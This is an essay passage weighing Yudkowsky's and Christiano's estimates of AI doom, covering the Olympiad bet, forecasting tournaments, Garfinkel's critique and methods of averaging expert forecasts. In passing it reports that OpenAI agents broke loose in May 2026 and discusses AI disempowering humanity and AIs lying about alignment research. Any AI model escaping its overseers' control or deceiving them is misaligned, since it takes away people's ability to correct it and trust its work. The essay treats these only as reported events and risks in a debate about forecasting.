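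The reviewer also complained that Christiano often answered Yudkowsky without first restating Yudkowsky's position, which made the post hard to follow, and that some of the post was a reaction to Yudkowsky's personal idiosyncrasies. A more serious complaint was that people on Christiano's side discuss which plan is most promising without saying that the overall course is reckless. The reviewer imagined a company planning a supernova near the solar system and promising, based on a theory nobody understands, to direct the blast away from Earth. In that case, the reviewer argued, nobody would be reassured to hear that the arguments for disaster were speculative.

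Christiano partly answers this in his list of agreements, where he first agrees that there is a good chance AI will disempower humanity. The supernova comparison justifies stopping at both a 20% risk and a 99% risk, so it can't show that Yudkowsky's higher figure is correct.

Yudkowsky objected to the review's description of him as inclined to solve problems on paper. He thinks neither theory nor experiments on weak, safe systems will be enough, and wants humanity to "back off and augment" its own intelligence before going on.

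### What the 2025 book added

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares had a chance to publish the arguments that Christiano had found missing. Harms, defending the book, denied that it was meant to justify their level of confidence. He said it argues that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism came from many years of looking for solutions and finding none, which a short introduction for the public could not convey. He thought a non-expert who finished the book about as pessimistic as they were would probably be making a mistake.

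Anyone who makes this defence concedes a good deal to Christiano. Years of failed attempts may be a good reason for Yudkowsky to be pessimistic, but readers can't examine those attempts in the book. Other researchers have also failed to find solutions, yet they haven't become nearly certain of disaster.

Bentham's Bulldog thought the authors too often gave parables where they needed arguments. He wrote that they relied on an analogy with evolution to show that AI would develop strange goals, and mostly ignored the ways in which evolution differs from training. Harms replied that they gave simple arguments first and then discussed intuitions at length because these help uninformed readers most, though he agreed that the main text did not fully explore those differences. The book's online material argues more directly that an AI trained to paint a barn red might come to like smooth arm movements,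 bright colours or approving looks, any of which would make it paint the barn. This shows why good behaviour in training is poor evidence of what an AI wants, but not that almost every set of goals it might acquire would lead to human extinction.

A commenter who had reviewed the book said that its authors had not argued for the claim in its title. He or she had wanted at least a summary of why they were so sure, and still could not explain why Yudkowsky was so much more confident than Christiano. A defender pointed to the main headings of *The Problem*: AI can surpass human abilities, superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. The commenter replied that someone could accept all four and still think there was much more than a 1% chance that the title claim was false.

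One commenter offered the analogy that people who build a house could exterminate every ant in the backyard but don't bother. Another replied that farmers using pesticides and people building dams kill animals over much larger areas. The first agreed, but pointed out that most species have survived humans, so the comparison suggests a risk but doesn't make extinction 99% likely.

Harms also argued that a lack of convincing evidence for an idea is not a reason to disbelieve it. A commenter objected that if the leading expert on a subject writes a whole book and the evidence in it is poor, that should count against the claim. Both can be right, depending on how much evidence one would expect to find if the claim were true. MIRI expects agreement about AGI to be hard to reach before it arrives, so a failure to persuade people is only weak evidence against its view. But for the same reason, MIRI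 can't expect outsiders to become nearly certain.

Harms defended Yudkowsky's confidence with reservations. He thought it fair to criticise Yudkowsky as overconfident, and called him "at the very least rhetorically bombastic". He added that Yudkowsky opposes giving specific probabilities of doom, partly because his own estimates have been extremely unstable. Harms thought that anyone who put the risk from superintelligence below 5% was overconfident or uninformed, but Christiano's estimates are well above that figure.

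### Holding to 99% when other experts disagree

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky attacked "modest epistemology", the habit of lowering one's confidence because others disagree. He thought people should ask whether those who disagree have incentives to get the answer right. One example was the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money. Its officials would not personally profit from a better policy, so he saw no need to assume that they knew best.

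Yudkowsky took the same attitude in his debate with Ngo. He said that political forecasters make well-calibrated predictions about murky questions without a detailed theory. He also said that someone lost in a forest should try to work out which way is north instead of dwelling on their ignorance, but should not walk as confidently as someone with a map. This is all compatible with Christiano's criticism, because Christiano had asked for arguments or successful predictions, and would have needed them even if nobody else had disagreed with Yudkowsky.

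Commenters on Harms's essay discussed how disagreement should affect confidence. A defender of Yudkowsky wrote that 99% is not very high confidence in log-odds, and that they were much more confident than that about many things. The reviewer who had criticized the book said they were too, but asked how many of those beliefs several people like Christiano thought were probably false. The reviewer could not think of any.

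Being 99% sure is ordinary when informed people agree. When they disagree, how much that should lower confidence depends on how often such people would reject a true claim and how often they would reject a false one. Suppose a careful expert would reject a true claim of this kind 10% of the time and a false one 50% of the time. One expert's rejection should then divide the odds by five, lowering someone's confidence from 99% to 95%. A second expert who independently rejected the claim would lower it to 80%.

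Yudkowsky could avoid this reduction if he knew why the others were wrong, because their disagreement would then be about as likely whether or not he was right. His defender suggested as the reason that other researchers place too much hope in unknown unknowns. But this repeats the rocket argument, which justifies 99% confidence only if the target is as narrow as Yudkowsky believes.

Yudkowsky has also used such disagreements as evidence for pessimism. In a remark that Harms quotes, he described two honest humans arguing about alignment while "people can't figure out who's right". He asked how those people would judge the claims of AIs, which he compared to aliens who might be lying. People's inability to settle such arguments is a good reason to doubt that they could check an AI's alignment research, and it is also a reason for onlookers to doubt that they can tell whether Yudkowsky's 99%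 is justified.

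## Forecasting records and how far to defer

Christiano wanted predictions from Yudkowsky, and by 2022 the two already had one on record. In November 2021 they had disagreed about whether an AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance that an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They staked credibility rather than money. Christiano treated the figures as exactly 8% and 16%, which made a gold medal twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on his own, and so one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained only about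 an eighth of a bit, because 92% is 1.1 times 84%.

Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the Olympiad's coordinators had graded Google's solutions by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its system's solutions. According to a comment under his post, Christiano confirmed the result.

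Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the outcome was not entirely clear-cut. He noted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that Christiano had mostly doubted AI could solve the hardest problem, giving it only a 4% chance, and neither system solved problem 6. But Yudkowsky had never given a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano could get no credit for being right. Christiano apparently wrote the settlement rules on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet. The rules allowed no partial credit, and five complete solutions were just enough for gold.

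Luck also played a part. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If the set had included one more hard problem, Yudkowsky might have lost, because 2025 was the last contest that counted.

Christiano had said in advance that if an AI won a gold medal, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He planned to change his mind somewhat less if the AI won without solving the hardest problems, as happened. These beliefs are about the speed of progress and affect estimates of the risk of doom only indirectly. For example, if someone thinks the risk of losing control is 40% if takeoff is abrupt and 15% if it is not, raising the chance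 of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50% raises their estimate of the overall risk from 22.5% to 27.5%.

Christiano first suggested that anyone who had trusted both men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. He soon moved this to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as a recommendation, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question. He was right to back away from it, because a high-school mathematics contest can't justify so large a change in the estimated risk of doom. Weighting Christiano's 20% and Yudkowsky's 99.5% equally gives about 60%, and doubling Yudkowsky's weight raises that to 73%.

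### How other forecasters did

People who want to defer to someone can look beyond Yudkowsky and Christiano. Later in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, including experts on the threats and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. One question asked when an AI would win Olympiad gold. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the participants' probabilities for 2025, and the table compares them with those from the bet and from one person who commented on it.

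| Forecaster | Chance of AI gold by 2025 | Bits gained or lost against Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| A commenter on the bet | 30% | +1.9 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | +1.0 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | +0.1 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | −1.8 |

Christiano did about as well as the tournament's experts and much better than its superforecasters. Yudkowsky forecast better than all of them, but his forecast was not especially bold. Another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would side with him, but he was uneasy that Yudkowsky had not taken the more contrarian position. The bet is therefore weak evidence of how well Yudkowsky forecasts when he disagrees with experts, as he does about doom.

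The tournament's forecasters made the same mistake on other AI questions. Across the Olympiad and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Predicting AI one year ahead seems easier. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on very hard mathematics and AI research engineering, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking.

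The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run forecasting accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. A newcomer who deferred to the best forecasters in this group would therefore not be steered towards either high or low estimates of doom, which weakens Christiano's demand for predictions a little. The evidence is thin, though, because only 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and many of those 38 had nothing to do with AI.

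A forecasting record can still cast doubt on a particular step in someone's reasoning. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%. When asked to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction. Their low figures therefore depended partly on doubting that AI would advance quickly, and they have already been wrong several times about the pace of AI progress.

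### What both views expected of the years since 2022

Christiano expected AI to give real help with research before it became catastrophically dangerous, and this has held so far. AI systems now prove new theorems and do a growing share of the leading developers' research, and people have not lost control of the future. AI's contribution to alignment research is harder to judge, because people have to be able to check the work.

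He also expected researchers to be able to study alignment failures before the critical try. A serious one occurred in May 2026, when OpenAI agents broke loose. People survived it and can investigate what went wrong.

Yudkowsky's view fits these events too. He had allowed for a period of half-capable AI, and nobody has yet built an AI able to overpower humanity. Suppose that what has happened since 2022 had a 90% chance under Christiano's view and a 60% chance under Yudkowsky's. It would then favour Christiano by 0.6 bits, less than Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad.

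The two men had tried to find sharper tests. In the comments on the bet, Yudkowsky wrote that he had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends, a $10 trillion training run for a single AI model, and ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year. None of these has happened, but Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much, or a training run of that size to happen before people had faced the main alignment risk.

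Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth but saw a problem. Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, so Christiano would have to pay him just before the end, under somewhat arbitrary conditions. They also looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make a really surprising prediction, but found no clear disagreement that would be resolved soon enough. This partly excuses Yudkowsky for having so few successful predictions, but it also gives other people little basis for trusting him on his record.

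### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined Yudkowsky's older predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, published in June 2022, the same month as Christiano's critique. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He also noted that Yudkowsky does not ask people to defer to him. Garfinkel put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

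Two of his examples are forecasts that plainly failed. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his own small team would probably build an AI that surpassed humans around 2008 or 2010. His institute was then developing a programming language, Flare, to build it with.

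Garfinkel's next example comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to build an AI that could rewrite its own code and soon transform the world. He thought it would need little computing power. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had stressed more than Yudkowsky. Garfinkel admitted that Hanson had also praised a project that now looks like a dead end.

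Garfinkel also accused Yudkowsky of treating his early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive despite large gaps in them, and of relying too heavily on theorems about rational choice to predict how AI would behave. He complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Christiano had also mentioned that Yudkowsky lost a bet that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, a particle whose discovery they announced in 2012. One bet about physics is weak evidence about AI, but Yudkowsky did bet against the experts, and they were right.

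#### Selective examples

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, strongly disliked Garfinkel's post. He compared the 1999 forecast to a silly high-school essay and pointed out that Yudkowsky had called the 2001 forecast "only a guess". Yudkowsky also tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Habryka didn't think the more recent examples were mistakes, and he still expected AI progress to be highly discontinuous. He was confident that he could write an even more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism.

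Garfinkel said from the start that his examples were cherry-picked and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought a biased sample was fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. But readers can't estimate how often Yudkowsky is wrong from a list of his failures alone. A perfectly calibrated person who makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence will get about six wrong, and a critic could list only those six.

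Garfinkel kept hearing that Yudkowsky has an exceptionally good forecasting record, and the examples count against that claim. They are weaker evidence of a lasting bias, since the two plain failures are more than 20 years old. The 2008 debate is more relevant because Yudkowsky was then an established writer on AI and was forecasting how AI would develop.

In a dialogue he published in 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that it was unfair to judge his youthful forecasts by modern standards, because hardly anyone put probability distributions on such forecasts in 1999. He credited his younger self with being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", where others would have hidden behind very wide ranges. He also disliked the argument that because he had once been foolish, nobody else could do better.

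Habryka took this as a straightforward admission of error. Garfinkel had wanted a more specific account of what Yudkowsky learned from wrongly expecting nanotechnology to kill everyone, and how he applied it to AI. The dialogue explains how Yudkowsky's methods improved, but not why his present confidence about AI deserves more trust.

#### Originality against accuracy

Ngo made a different objection. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought people should still defer more to the general direction of his views than to almost anyone else's. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will inevitably have a mixed track record, and that researchers with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made any big claims.

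Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. The first person to take a neglected theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some are early only because they became confident before the evidence justified it. This is a good reply with respect to the 99.5% estimate. Yudkowsky's originality is a reason to study the danger he identified. Many people now do, and most of them do not share his estimate.

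After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim, because he had listed evidence against Yudkowsky without showing how to weigh it against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insight. He said he should have explained how he found the examples, and he thought he might drop the one about rational choice. He still believed that people should publicly discuss the records of influential thinkers, and that Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He rejected the comparison with a school essay, because few young people start an organisation and spend years on a danger they expect to kill everyone within about a decade.

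### Options for people who cannot judge the arguments

Someone who defers to a single expert first has to know what that expert believes. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was around 95%, and that people who sometimes attributed 99.99% to him were assuming that his claims were never too pessimistic. Ngo also pointed out that some people give the estimate they reach through their own reasoning, while others first adjust it for what everyone else thinks. Taking both kinds of estimate at face value favours people who have already deferred to others.

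The exact probability of AI doom can matter a great deal. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave the example of preventing engineered pandemics. Preventing a pandemic won't save humanity if AI kills everyone anyway, so the long-run value of the work is proportional to the chance that AI doesn't. A 50% risk from AI halves that value, a 95% risk divides it by 20, and a 99.99% risk divides it by 10,000. Someone dividing money between the two dangers therefore needs an estimate of the risk from AI, which the advice to take AI seriously doesn't provide.

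Averaging several experts' forecasts protects against relying on one bad expert. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. But the result depends on the choice of experts and the averaging method. The ordinary average of Christiano's 20% and Yudkowsky's 99.5% is about 60%, but averaging their log-odds gives 88%. If Garfinkel joins them at, say, 4%, the ordinary average is 41%, the log-odds average is 56% and the median is 20%. These estimates also don't refer to the same outcome. Garfinkel added that people who choose to spend years on AI risk are probably more worried than others who could judge it equally well.

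Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected that averaging Christiano's and Yudkowsky's conclusions does not produce a coherent model. The two men expect different futures, and neither view implies a probability of 60%. Someone unsure which of them is right could still reasonably bet at 60%, but a person making plans should prepare for both futures rather than for a compromise between them.

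Ngo suggested that instead of combining the experts' probabilities, people could give each worldview a share of their money or time and follow it on the questions that matter most under that worldview. He gave Yudkowsky's worldview about 15–20%. He thought this would make people's decisions less sensitive to any single estimate, but Shah replied that the shares themselves matter, because cutting a worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of all the resources.

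People can also use experts mainly to choose which arguments to examine, which Ngo considered the most valuable form of deference. A newcomer could take from Yudkowsky the problem of the critical try, and from Christiano the question of how much people can learn before it, without adopting either man's probability. This works well for people with time to study the arguments, such as researchers. A funder who has to decide this month still needs a number. They could follow another commenter's advice to move towards Yudkowsky's estimate without adopting it, and think "we're probably doomed" but not that the chance is 99%.
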